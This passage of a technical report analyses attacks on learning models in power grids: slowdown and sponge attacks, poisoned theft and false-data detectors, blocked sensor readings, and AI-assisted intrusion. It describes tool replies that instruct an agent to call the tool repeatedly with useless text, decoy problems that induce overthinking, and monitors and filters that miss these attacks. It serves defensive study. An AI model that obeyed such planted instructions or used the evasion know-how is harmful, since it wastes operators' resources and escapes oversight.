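*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), which studies robots that read text in their surroundings, found that arbitrary text does not reliably slow them down. The strongest triggers combined several demands, such as a numerical scenario and an ethical conflict. Models can also slow down without an attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models reasoned in loops when a problem lacked essential information, instead of declining to answer. An alarm assistant could lack such information whenever a substation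 stops reporting.

The largest increases come from agents, which are language models that call other programs, known as tools, and use the replies to decide what to do next. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls one tool. The tool's replies contain instructions to call it again with long, useless text, until it eventually returns the correct result. One agent's output rose from 260 to 81,830 tokens per question, but the agent still completed 96.2% of its tasks, compared with 98.1% without the attack. At 100 tokens a second, that output would take nearly 14 minutes to generate.

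The throughput of other programs on the same processors also fell, by about half on average and by 66% in the worst case. If a detector shared a processor with such an agent and lost 66% of its speed, each record in the queue example would take about 117 milliseconds and a backlog would build up, but losing half its speed would not cause a backlog.

Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in an emulator with simple tasks and prepared tool replies. *Clawdrain* (2026) says there is still little evidence from deployed agents about a related attack, in which a third party writes wasteful instructions that an agent keeps and reuses.

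### Which grid tasks a slow model would harm

A delay matters only if it is long compared with the time the task allows. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates, not requirements from a standard.

| Task | Time available | Effect of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Protection messages | Milliseconds | A model that needs 40 milliseconds is too slow to approve each message even without an attack |
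| Control-room scans | Seconds | One answer in 120 milliseconds is on time, but a 12-second backlog covers several scans |
| State estimation | Minutes | A 40-millisecond check would have to become thousands of times slower to miss a five-minute cycle |
| Day-ahead forecasts | Hours | A one-second forecast would take 100 minutes even if it became 6,000 times slower |

Slowing a detector that examines copies of protection messages would delay its alarm but not the messages themselves. Slowing computation would most harm models that handle a continuous stream of data, because their delays accumulate. A day-ahead forecaster is a poor target because it runs only occasionally and has hours to finish.

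There is little direct evidence about sponge attacks on grid models. Sánchez and colleagues found none in their 2024 survey of 34 grid studies. Two of the studies dealt with availability, one on detecting electricity theft and the other on detecting false measurements, and both used indiscriminate poisoning. The availability experiments in Sánchez Collado's 2026 dissertation also use indiscriminate poisoning.

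Sponge attacks may not matter much for most of the grid. Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that utilities run most of these models in data centres with enough computing power, not on substation equipment. The models also need nearly the same amount of computation for every input. A random forest, for example, applies no more tests to an input than the depth of its trees allows. This objection seems right for load forecasting and most fault recognition.

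Small devices in substations, which Sánchez and colleagues describe as resource-constrained, are easier to overload. If a cheaper processor took 90 milliseconds per record in the queue example, it would be busy 90% of the time, and an increase of just over 11% in processing time would overload it. Sponge poisoning could cause that increase if the chip skips zeros and the delay rises nearly as much as the energy use. Extra computation also produces heat, and Shumailov and colleagues note that modern processors slow down to avoid overheating. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) points out that the first sponge studies did not examine devices with tight limits on energy and delay.

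The objection also fails for language-model assistants such as EPRI's alarm tool, because the amount of computation they use varies widely and they read text that an attacker may be able to influence. An assistant that runs on site, like the alarm dashboard in Choi's presentation, may have only one or two processors. Operators would probably notice if an attack slowed the assistant, but they are most likely to need a quick answer during a storm or an intrusion, when there are many alarms to read.

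### Limits on time and cost

Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring how much time or energy ordinary inputs take, then stopping any computation that takes much more. With a limit of 90 milliseconds, the detector in the queue example would process at least 11 records a second and never build up a lasting backlog.

Records whose analysis exceeded the computation limit would have no label, however. If the system let unlabelled messages through, an attacker could get a hostile message past the detector by making its analysis exceed the limit. That would turn an attack on availability into an integrity violation, unless operators could see which messages the detector had skipped. If the system blocked unlabelled messages instead, some legitimate commands would not arrive. Even if only 1% of legitimate records exceeded the limit, 8,640 of them would go unlabelled each day.

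Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing real-time systems for the worst case, which is practical when the worst case is close to the average. An operator could turn off zero-skipping to remove the variation that sponge inputs exploit, but every input would then use as much energy as the attack could have caused. Buying a processor fast enough for the worst case would be better for a small detector, but impractical for a language model whose worst case is hundreds of times its average.

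Agents need a limit on the number of tokens or tool calls instead. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, such limits reduced the computation used but did not stop the attack, which used up most of the allowance. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, an attacker could still make an answer that normally takes 260 tokens use 38 times as many.

Limits can also interrupt legitimate work. *OverServe* (2026) tested an agent with a tool that accurately reported background updates. The agent made five tool calls when nothing was changing. When updates kept arriving, it made 40 calls, 36 of which only checked the status, and it reached its 40-turn limit in every run. A grid assistant could behave the same way during a storm, when alarms and switching operations change the state of the grid every few seconds. Raising the limit for emergencies would help the assistant finish, but it would also let an attacker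 waste more computing power when it is scarcest.

Another option is to fix the amount of reasoning in advance. Kumar and colleagues recommend basing it on the user's question alone, because an attacker may have altered the documents that the model reads. But a short question such as "Why did this line trip?" can have a simple answer or require a long investigation.

### Screening inputs and separating critical tasks

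Inputs that require heavy computation are easiest to screen for when they look unusual. A language-model service can count tokens instead of characters before it starts work, which would catch the string of letters and slashes but miss a short decoy problem written in ordinary language. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source filters for malicious instructions, and none flagged the attack.

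Another defense used a separate language model to remove irrelevant text from the documents first. When the decoy was closely tied to the surrounding text, this eliminated the extra reasoning but cut accuracy from 60% to 30%, probably because the filter removed useful information too. With a general-purpose decoy, most of the extra reasoning remained and no answers were correct. Rewording the documents worked better, but accuracy still fell to between 40% and 50%.

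The attack on tools is also hard to detect by monitoring an agent's behaviour, because it looks like a long but successful task. The safety monitors that Zhou and colleagues tested flagged it less than 3% of the time. Comparing the number of calls in each task with the usual number for similar questions should catch more attacks, although long tasks are also normal during a major fault.

Running models on separate hardware limits the damage even if nobody recognises the attack. If the intrusion detector has its own processor, an assistant that uses too much computation cannot slow it down. The drawback is that the separate hardware stands idle most of the time (60% in the queue example).

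Where a separate processor is too expensive, the detector can handle the most important messages first. If one record in ten is a breaker command, these commands take up only 12% of the processor's time even when every record takes 120 milliseconds. The backlog then consists of less urgent records. An attacker who can send breaker commands that take long to analyse could still fill the priority queue, so the utility would also have to authenticate those messages before the model analyses them.

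## Denial of service by useless output or missing input

A learning model that produces output on time can still be unavailable if it makes so many mistakes that operators stop using it, or if it lacks the measurements it needs. An attacker can cause mistakes through indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers the model's overall performance. To withhold measurements, an attacker only has to interrupt the connection between the sensors and the control room.

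### How false alarms hide a real one

Suppose an intrusion detector judges network traffic in one-minute windows, 1,440 a day. One window contains a real attack, and the detector catches it. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other 1,439 windows that it also labels as attacks. The table assumes that checking an alarm takes ten minutes:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Time to check them all |
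|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 41% | 24 minutes |
| 1% | 14 | 6.5% | 2.6 hours |
| 5% | 72 | 1.4% | 12 hours |

The detector catches the attack in every row and labels 95% of windows correctly even in the last row. But an operator who has already checked 30 false alarms that day has little reason to check the next one.

If a share π of the windows contains attacks, and the detector catches a share D of them with a false-alarm rate of F, the share of alarms that are real is

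πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

When attacks are rare, F matters far more than D. With one attack a month instead of one a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% still produces about 43 false alarms for every real one, and a rate of 5% produces about 2,160.

Some detectors raise too many false alarms even when no one is attacking them. According to *Ai-enabled framework for anomaly detection in power distribution networks*, rule-based methods and traditional learning models often do this. An attacker may only have to make such a detector slightly worse for its output to become useless.

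The evidence on how operators respond to such floods is indirect. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes the alarm system of a physics laboratory's cooling plant, which follows an American standard for the process industries. Critical alarms notify staff at any hour, but non-critical alarms that occur at night wait until business hours. Staff can also temporarily silence, or "shelve", an alarm. These features suggest that engineers expect people to have limited attention for alarms, but they do not show how many false alarms it takes before staff ignore a detector. If a utility with similar rules responded to a flood by reclassifying a detector's alarms as non-critical, staff would not be notified of an attack it detected at night until business hours.

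### Theft detectors that learn from undetected theft

Both availability studies in the survey by Sánchez and colleagues come from a group led by the same researcher. In the earlier study, *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids*, Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2021) used half-hourly readings from 3,000 Irish homes over 18 months. They simulated theft by altering genuine records in six ways, such as reporting a fixed fraction of the real consumption, reporting zero for part of the day, or reversing the order of the day's readings so that the highest consumption falls in the cheapest hours.

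To poison the training data, they labelled false records from 10%, 20% or 30% of customers as honest. Across seven standard detectors, the share of thefts detected fell by about 4, 9 and 15 percentage points on average. The table shows a weak detector, the best of the seven, and a new one that the researchers designed to resist poisoning:

| Detector | Measure | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
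| Random forest | Thefts detected | 82.2% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 66.8% |
| | False-alarm rate | 17.6% | 20.3% | 26.4% | 33.3% |
| Autoencoder | Thefts detected | 94.1% | 90.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% |
| | False-alarm rate | 5.2% | 9.2% | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| New detector | Thefts detected | 95.2% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| | False-alarm rate | 2.9% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.8% |

The rise in false alarms is the greater threat to availability. With 30% of customers poisoned, the autoencoder's precision is still 80.6%, but only because half of the test records are thefts. If 30 of the 3,000 customers stole electricity on a given day, the clean autoencoder would catch 28 of them and flag 154 honest customers. The poisoned one would catch 24 and flag 546 honest customers, so the share of flags that are correct would fall from 15% to 4%. Because theft is rarely urgent, a utility could still get some use from the poisoned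 autoencoder by waiting until a customer has been flagged many times, but it cannot wait that long to respond to intrusion alarms.

Takiddin and colleagues chose these levels of poisoning because their clean detectors missed 6% to 20% of thefts, which a utility would then record as honest data. But these percentages are of thefts, not of all customers. If 1% of customers steal and the detector misses a fifth of them, only about 0.2% of the customers labelled honest are thieves. Accidental poisoning would therefore be very weak, and a deliberate attacker would need false records from 900 of the 3,000 homes to reach the highest level.

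A utility could instead train a separate detector for each customer. In the experiment, these detectors lost about 16 points on average at the highest level, only slightly more than the shared ones. But the researchers altered the same share of data in both cases. A customer who steals from the first day controls all the data for their own detector, while a shared detector learns mostly from other customers' data. The shared detector is therefore probably safer than the comparison suggests.

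### Detectors of false measurements

Two years later, *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning* (Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, 2023) ran a similar test on detectors of false grid measurements. It simulated six months of readings, one every 15 minutes, on grids with 14, 39 and 118 buses, each in ten layouts. The attacks changed readings slightly or replaced them with earlier ones. In the poisoned training data, 10%, 20% or 30% of the records labelled normal were really attacks.

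The table shows how much the share of attacks detected fell, in percentage points. Six of the detectors ignore how the lines connect the buses, while a graph network takes this into account. The researchers designed the last detector themselves.

| Grid | Detector | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | Six that ignore the layout | 3.1–6.8 | 7.7–15.6 | 13.8–26.4 |
| | Graph network | 2.3 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
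| | New detector | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 39 buses | Six that ignore the layout | 2.5–5.8 | 6.4–13.3 | 11.8–22.5 |
| | Graph network | 2.2 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| | New detector | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 118 buses | Six that ignore the layout | 2.0–4.6 | 5.3–10.8 | 9.9–18.2 |
| | Graph network | 1.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| | New detector | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Some of the largest losses matter least because no control room would have used the model even before it was poisoned. On the 14-bus grid, a support vector machine raised false alarms on 38.6% of normal readings before any poisoning. At the highest level of poisoning, it flagged 39.7% of attacks and 62.6% of normal readings, so reversing its labels would have improved it.

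The graph network on the 118-bus grid is a better test, because operators might rely on it. It detected 96.1% of attacks when clean and 87.2% at the highest level, and its false-alarm rate rose from 2.6% to 11.1%. If it judged the whole grid every 15 minutes, false alarms would rise from two or three a day to about 11. That would annoy operators, but they might well keep using it.

The 30% level is also hard to reach. The researchers again justify it by the share of attacks that their detectors miss, but the poisoned share depends on how often attacks happen. For 30% of the supposedly normal records to be false, an attacker would have to falsify measurements undetected for about seven hours a day. An attacker who can do that has already violated the grid's integrity, and the damage to a future detector would be a side effect.

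### Whether lower accuracy amounts to denial of service

Sánchez Collado treats the random noise that lowered the power-quality network's accuracy from 98.15% to 69.45% as an attack on availability. A utility that tested and rejected the network would have to do without it until engineers trained a replacement, but the effect could be quite different if nobody tested the network.

The dissertation shows every error from one poisoned run, in which the network labelled about 79% of 25,000 test signals correctly. It labelled all 1,445 normal signals correctly, so it raised no false alarms. But it also labelled all 1,425 brief transients as normal, along with 313 other disturbances. It probably missed the transients because most of a wave with a brief transient looks normal. Operators would have seen a shorter list of events than usual and had no reason to distrust it. By the rule of reliance,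 this is an integrity violation, even though the noise was random and the attacker had no particular error in mind.

Substation equipment sets its clocks by satellite signals, which an attacker can imitate. In another experiment, Sánchez Collado simulated the effect of such an attack on the Sampled Values detector by shifting the recorded times in its training data and retraining it. The simulation altered 68,303 of 84,000 records, or 81%. Accuracy fell from 99.52% to between 93.30% and 97.78%, depending on how the time error developed.

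That is a small loss for so much altered data, and on this evidence it does not amount to denial of service. The S7 detector's fall to 68.44%, described earlier, is a stronger candidate. Still, the share of wrong labels here rose up to 14-fold, from 0.48% to 6.70%. If the new errors were all false alarms, they could make the detector useless, as the 5% rate did in the first example. But the dissertation reports only accuracy, as it does for the S7 detector, so the errors could also be missed attacks.

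Each record in that dataset is a single message, and a measuring device may send 4,000 of them a second. At that rate, the clean detector would mislabel about 19 messages a second, and the most damaged one 268. Operators could not use either detector without software that combined the labels into a few alarms, so the effect of the attack would depend on how that software worked.

The detector may also have been fragile because it had learned when the laboratory ran its attacks. The explanation methods ranked the absolute time of a message among the detector's most important features, and in a recorded dataset that time can indicate whether an attack was under way. Those times will not recur in a real substation, so a detector that had learned them would perform worse there with or without false time signals. Removing the absolute time and keeping the intervals between messages would make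 the test more informative.

### Sensors that fall silent

Missing measurements can make a detector fail without any change to its training. Suppose a detector computes the score 2a + b − 3 from two readings and raises an alarm if the score is above zero. During an attack, a is 1.2 and b is 0.9, so the score is 0.3 and the detector raises an alarm. If b does not arrive and the control system records it as zero, the score is −0.6 and the detector raises no alarm.

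In a linear model, replacing a reading x with zero changes the score by −wx, where w is the reading's weight. An attacker who wants to suppress an alarm therefore blocks the readings with the largest values of wx.

*@PAD* (Ozdagli, Barreto and Koutsoukos, 2020) extended this idea to neural networks. A ReLU network behaves like a linear model as long as the same neurons stay active. The network in the paper had five hidden neurons, so there were 32 combinations of active and inactive neurons. A program went through the combinations, looking for a few readings whose loss would change the label from "attack" to "normal", and stopped at the first success. With 20 neurons there would be over a million combinations, so the worst-case search quickly becomes impractical as the network grows.

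The network had learned to distinguish attacks from ordinary faults and maintenance on a small transmission system with four breakers. Its 128 inputs came from four phasor measurement units, which record voltages and currents together with their phase angles, and from control-panel logs. The test data contained 774 attack events and 220 normal ones. The attacker knew the network and blocked readings only during attack events:

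| Readings blocked | Accuracy | Attack events detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.23% | 708 of 774 |
| 1 | 31.08% | 202 of 774 |
| 3 | 16.29% | 55 of 774 |
| 6 | 12.77% | 20 of 774 |

Losing one well-chosen sensor reading was enough to hide most attacks from the detector. The loss was a denial of service for the sensors but an integrity violation for the detector, because the detector kept running and operators would have trusted its output.

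However, the network was already a poor detector before anyone blocked a reading. It raised false alarms on 113 of the 220 normal events, so operators might already have been ignoring them. Blocking a single reading is also more precise than most real interruptions. Each phasor measurement unit supplied 29 of the inputs, so cutting its connection would remove all 29 at once, and an operator would probably notice. The best single reading to block could also differ from one event to the next.

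### Training models on damaged data

One way to limit the damage is to train models that depend less on any one record or reading. The new theft detector by Takiddin and colleagues starts with an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce normal consumption but reproduces theft badly. Further layers detect patterns over time in its output, and a final layer classifies the result as theft or normal use. Connecting the parts in sequence mattered, since when the researchers averaged the outputs of three separate models instead, the share of thefts detected still fell from 94.6% to 81.3% at the highest level of poisoning.

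This resistance did not carry over to another task. In the 2023 study, a sequential detector of similar design lost 13.8 points on the 14-bus grid, compared with 3 points on electricity theft. The graph-based detector that replaced it did much better, but it needs a threshold for its reproduction error, above which it raises an alarm. The researchers set this threshold using separate data with correct labels, which a utility that has unknowingly labelled attacks as normal may not have.

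Both studies also drew the poisoned records and the test attacks from the same six types. Neither tested an attacker who designs false records to defeat the new detector. Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022), in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, likewise noted a lack of research on poisoning attacks against detectors of false smart-meter data.

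Ozdagli and colleagues tried adversarial training as a defence against missing readings. They trained a second network on one quarter original data and three quarters data with blocked readings. Accuracy rose from 31% to 39% with one reading blocked, and from 13% to 20% with six. The second network was about 80% accurate against the attacks computed for the first one, but the attacker could compute new ones. Leaving out random readings during training takes less computation and should help with ordinary equipment failures. It offers less protection against an attacker, who will not choose which readings to block at random.

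### Grouping alarms

Operators can make a noisy detector more useful without retraining it. The alarm system described in *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* uses delays to keep brief disturbances from raising an alarm, and dead bands to stop an alarm from switching on and off when a reading hovers around its limit.

An intrusion detector could similarly wait for two suspicious windows in a row before raising an alarm. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 5% would fall to 0.25%, and the 72 false alarms a day would become fewer than four. But the real attack in the first example occupies only one window, so the detector would not alert the operators to it. A poisoned detector's errors are also unlikely to be independent, because it tends to make the same mistake whenever the same kind of traffic appears.

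Software can also combine related alarms into one entry. If 60 of the 72 false alarms come from one relay, the operator sees 13 entries, plus one for the real attack if it involves another device. An attacker who knows how the grouping works could set off false alarms on the relay they intend to attack, so that the real alarm joins an entry that the operator has already dismissed.

### Filling in missing readings

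Imputation replaces a missing reading with an estimate, which is usually better than recording a zero. The simplest estimate is the average of past values, which Sánchez Collado's intrusion detectors use to fill gaps in their data. In the example with the score 2a + b − 3, suppose b is missing and its average is 0.7. The score is then 0.1 and the alarm still sounds. If the average is 0.5, the score is −0.1 and the detector misses the attack. Averages are least reliable during the unusual events that a detector is supposed to find.

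An estimate based on the other current readings can track such events. But it always agrees with those readings, so it does not protect against the combined attacks Pan and colleagues studied, in which the attacker blocks one meter and falsifies another.

The control system should at least mark estimated readings, so that neither the model nor the operators treat them as measurements. A detector could also report when it has too few real readings for a reliable result. Operators would then know not to take the absence of alarms as a good sign, but an attacker could disable the detector by blocking enough sensors.

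## Evidence that the attacks would work outside the laboratory

Researchers have tested nearly all attacks on grid models by using recorded or simulated data to attack their own models. A utility can learn little from a high success rate in such a test unless other people can reproduce the result and a real attacker could send the altered data. Even then, a model's wrong answer harms customers only if it gets past the grid's ordinary protections.

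### Repeating the published results

The 2024 survey by Sánchez and colleagues covers 34 studies of attacks on grid models, published from 2019 to early 2024. Of these, 32 concern integrity and two concern availability. Four of the integrity studies also touch on confidentiality because the researchers built surrogate models.

Only six of the studies, or 18%, supplied source code, compared with 39% of machine learning papers at leading security conferences. Five of the six programs needed repairs before they would run, as did 82% of the programs from those conferences, so grid researchers' code seems no less reliable than other people's.

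Some of the failures involve work described earlier. Sánchez and colleagues could not check the results of Chen, Tan and Zhang's attack on Swiss load forecasts because the code lacked a data file. Code from Tian, Wang and colleagues for misleading waveform recognition also lacked files. In a third case, the target model ran after several repairs but gave slightly different results, even with the same random seed.

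The program that did run came from a study co-written by all three of the survey's authors. It attacks a Modbus detector by changing the detector's two most influential features, as in the experiment described earlier. The results matched the study's, but a repetition by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

The general finding that small, well-chosen changes mislead grid models is fairly secure despite the missing files, because many groups have found it and, for linear models, it follows from the arithmetic. The exact success rates are much less certain. Ten of the 34 studies tested only white-box attackers, and an attacker without inside knowledge of the model would probably do worse. Success rates can also depend heavily on settings, which may be why the two 2020 studies of poisoning a water plant's detector, described earlier, disagreed. Without the code, a utility cannot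 easily find out which result applies to its own detector.

### From altered numbers to real messages

Most intrusion detectors do not examine network traffic directly. They work from features that software calculates from it:

x = φ(z)

The calculation φ turns the real traffic z into a list of features x. Many researchers work in the feature space, where they change x until the model gives the wrong label. A real attacker works in the problem space and has to produce traffic z′ for which φ(z′) equals the altered features, but such traffic may not exist.

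Suppose a minute of traffic contains 100 packets with an average length of 60 bytes, and the attacker wants to disguise it by raising the count to 105 without changing the average. Adding five harmless 30-byte packets gives the right count but lowers the average to 58.6 bytes. Such by-products, which Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call side-effect features in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, can make the disguise fail.

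Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for an attack in the problem space:

- The attacker must be able to make the changes. Someone who can add packets to a network may have no way to remove any.
- The altered object must keep its function. A disguised command to open a breaker still has to open it.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive any processing that comes before the model, such as a filter that discards malformed packets.

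They designed an attack on detectors of malicious Android apps to meet these conditions. In tests with a dataset of 170,000 apps, they produced thousands of disguised apps that evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of it. Each app took a few minutes to produce. Defenders therefore cannot rely on the difficulty of working in the problem space. But an app has room for extra code, while many grid messages have a fixed format, so an attacker on the grid may have fewer changes to choose from.

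Mutua and colleagues criticised earlier grid studies for ignoring such conditions, yet one of their own examples breaks them. They altered recorded data from a testbed with two generators and four relays to hide an attack from a detector. The table gives the frequency at each relay, in hertz, before and after changes of increasing strength:

| | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Relay 3 | Relay 4 | Largest difference |
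|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.986 | 59.986 | 59.984 | 59.988 | 0.004 |
| Weakest change | 60.059 | 60.196 | 60.294 | 60.468 | 0.409 |
| Medium change | 61.574 | 61.754 | 61.537 | 61.643 | 0.217 |
| Strongest change | 62.566 | 62.676 | 62.464 | 62.376 | 0.300 |

A message can carry any of these numbers, but generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency is almost the same everywhere except briefly during a disturbance. If relays 2 and 4 stayed 0.3 hertz apart, as in the last row, the voltage waves at the two relays would drift apart by a full cycle every 3.3 seconds, which cannot happen on a grid running in step. A rule that compares the four relays would flag all three altered versions, most clearly the one with the weakest change.

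Mutua and colleagues conclude that the undetected attack could damage the system, because frequencies above 60.3 hertz can cause problems. However, altering a reading does not make a generator turn faster, so damage could follow only if a device or an operator acted on the false reading.

The Modbus study that Sánchez and colleagues repeated has a similar weakness. It kept each feature between the lowest and highest values in the recorded data, but two values can each be normal and still never occur together. For example, a standard Modbus request to read registers has a five-byte data unit, so a length of 12 bytes is wrong for it, though that length may be normal for another kind of message.

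This problem is smaller for attacks on forecasts and measurements. A load forecaster can use a false temperature directly, and the false measurements used in data injection attacks already satisfy the grid's equations.

### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Physical effects such as lost load, over many days and without risk | Anything the researchers did not build in, such as emergency purchases of power |
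| Recorded data | Whether a model mislabels altered traffic or measurements | How devices, the grid and staff would respond |
| Hardware testbed | Whether real devices accept altered messages, and how quickly they react | The size and variety of a real grid, and usually its operators |

These categories overlap. Mutua and colleagues describe their data as real-world, but the recordings come from a small testbed, not a working utility. Sánchez and colleagues use the Karlsruhe laboratory, which connects real control and protection devices to equipment that simulates the physical process. A test there can show that a relay accepts a false message, but not how a national grid would respond when the relay acts on it.

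Sánchez Collado argues in the dissertation that altered grid data must obey electrical laws and communication protocols, so testing attacks on smart grids requires experiments in the problem space. This is true for intrusion detectors, but for load forecasters, a better simulation of the operators' response would probably add more than such experiments, because altering the input is the easier part of the attack.

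Erba and colleagues' live trial on a water testbed comes closer to a real attack than most grid experiments because the disturbances were real, although the changes to the readings were not. In an equally convincing grid test, altered messages would pass through real equipment to a detector, and trained operators would work from the detector's output.

### Recent attacks that did not target learning models

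Published accounts of recent attacks on energy systems describe much simpler methods. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, published the main account, *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The attackers entered the farms' networks through internet-facing devices that did not require a second login step. They then used default passwords to disable controllers and, in two cases, protective relays.

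The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software detected a program overwriting decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 computers.

The attackers did more damage at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they reached it from a wind farm through a private mobile network and stopped several controllers. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, so the outage was short and customers kept their heat and electricity.

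Investigators disagree about who was responsible. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska blamed a group with links to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to a different group.

Attackers have since disrupted other infrastructure. In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, Sabin (2026) cites a report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the wider power supply. In some US towns, attackers changed the water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution.

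None of these accounts describes a deliberate attack on a learning model, but they cover only a few incidents, and such an attack could be hard to recognise. Staff at the smaller Polish plant first blamed a contractor's engineers because maintenance was under way. Resetting the controllers also erased their logs. A utility could even more easily blame the weather for a false load forecast.

The Polish attackers already had enough access to disable equipment. They would also have needed suitable training data, a surrogate model and convincing false traffic to mislead a learning detector in the same substation. That extra work would make little sense for an attacker who wants quick and visible destruction, but it could be worthwhile for one who wants to stay hidden for months, or who can reach only a weather feed or a supplier's training data.

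### Protections between a wrong answer and a blackout

Protective relays measure current and voltage locally and open a breaker when the values cross set limits. They normally operate without input from a load forecaster or an intrusion detector, so a wrong output from either does not stop them from protecting equipment.

Relays do not guarantee that customers keep their power, however. Suppose three parallel lines each carry 80 megawatts and have a limit of 100. If a controller mistakenly opens one line, the other two carry 120 megawatts each. Their relays may then disconnect them too, which protects the lines but leaves all three out of service. Relays also cannot help if an attacker has disabled them, as happened at two Polish sites, or has changed their settings.

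Operators can reject an implausible forecast, call another control room or undo a switching action. They can do less when an automatic controller acts within seconds or when their screens show false measurements. They may also have to work without their usual systems for a long time. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

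Spare capacity can cover errors that nobody notices in time. In Poland, analysts concluded that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. But a model's error can use up reserve that the grid needs for something else. Suppose an operator has 1,500 megawatts in reserve and a false forecast understates demand by 600. The reserve covers the error, and 900 megawatts remain. If a 1,200-megawatt generator then fails, which the full reserve could have covered, the grid is 300 megawatts short and some customers may lose power.

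Reserves also help less when several utilities make the same mistake. Neighbouring utilities that rely on the same false weather forecast could all run short of power on the same evening and have none to sell each other.

Operators and the simulations they use to check a model can both be wrong if they depend on the same false measurements. Relays are the best safeguard in that case because they use their own local measurements, but they act only after a problem has reached the equipment.

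### AI systems that help attackers get in

Attackers can also use AI as a tool against ordinary equipment. In a joint advisory in August 2026, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against poorly protected industrial controllers. The US agencies wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such scripts. They judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption.

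Experts told Sabin that AI helps attackers understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, but is not fundamentally changing how they break in. Previously, attackers might have needed to buy a device or study its manuals.

Using a language model does not always help attackers. CERT Polska thinks one probably wrote part of one of the file-destroying programs used in December 2025. That part overwrote only some of each file, apparently to save time, but was much slower than overwriting the whole file would have been.

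Tests suggest that the best models can now plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The strongest foreign open-weight model, which attackers could run on their own computers, succeeded in 36%. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the results hard to check, and the models only wrote plans without carrying them out.

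The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models could carry out an attack in a simulated network after gaining initial access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Defenders have used the same abilities. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to recreate attacks on a model of a water treatment plant. Anthropic reports that, by the laboratory's estimate, this took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had prepared tools for Claude in advance, so an attacker without such tools might need longer.

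None of these tests involved misleading a learning model, but they affect how realistic the assumptions behind such attacks are:

| What the attacker needs | Whether AI assistance makes it cheaper |
|---|---|
| A way into the industrial network | Yes, especially where devices are exposed or have default passwords |
| Knowledge of protocols and equipment | Yes, because much of it is in public documents |
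| Recordings of a particular grid | Partly. Software can sort the data quickly, but collecting it still takes time |
| A detector's verdicts | Only if the intruder can reach the detector or its alarm records |
| Control of many meters | Partly. Meters on one network may share a weakness, but separate substations may each need another break-in |

Attackers may need patience as much as speed. Recording enough measurements to learn a large grid's structure could take weeks, according to the earlier estimate for the method by Kim and colleagues. Harry Thomas, co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that AI could map an industrial network quietly without the time limits that human attackers face. The same tool could presumably record measurements during that time.

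Easier access weakens a common objection to the laboratory experiments, that an outsider could never read or alter the data. It also makes direct sabotage easier, so attackers may still prefer to shut down a controller rather than mislead a model.

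## Defences, fallback and the conflicts between the three goals

A utility can limit the harm from a learning model's wrong or missing answers, even though it cannot make the model immune to attack. Saman Zonouz, who studies power system security, takes this view in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). The aim is to keep the grid operating safely even after somebody has compromised one of its AI systems. Zonouz also helped plan a public US National Academies workshop on AI in the electricity system, scheduled for 26 October 2026, and was due to lead its session on cybersecurity and resilience.

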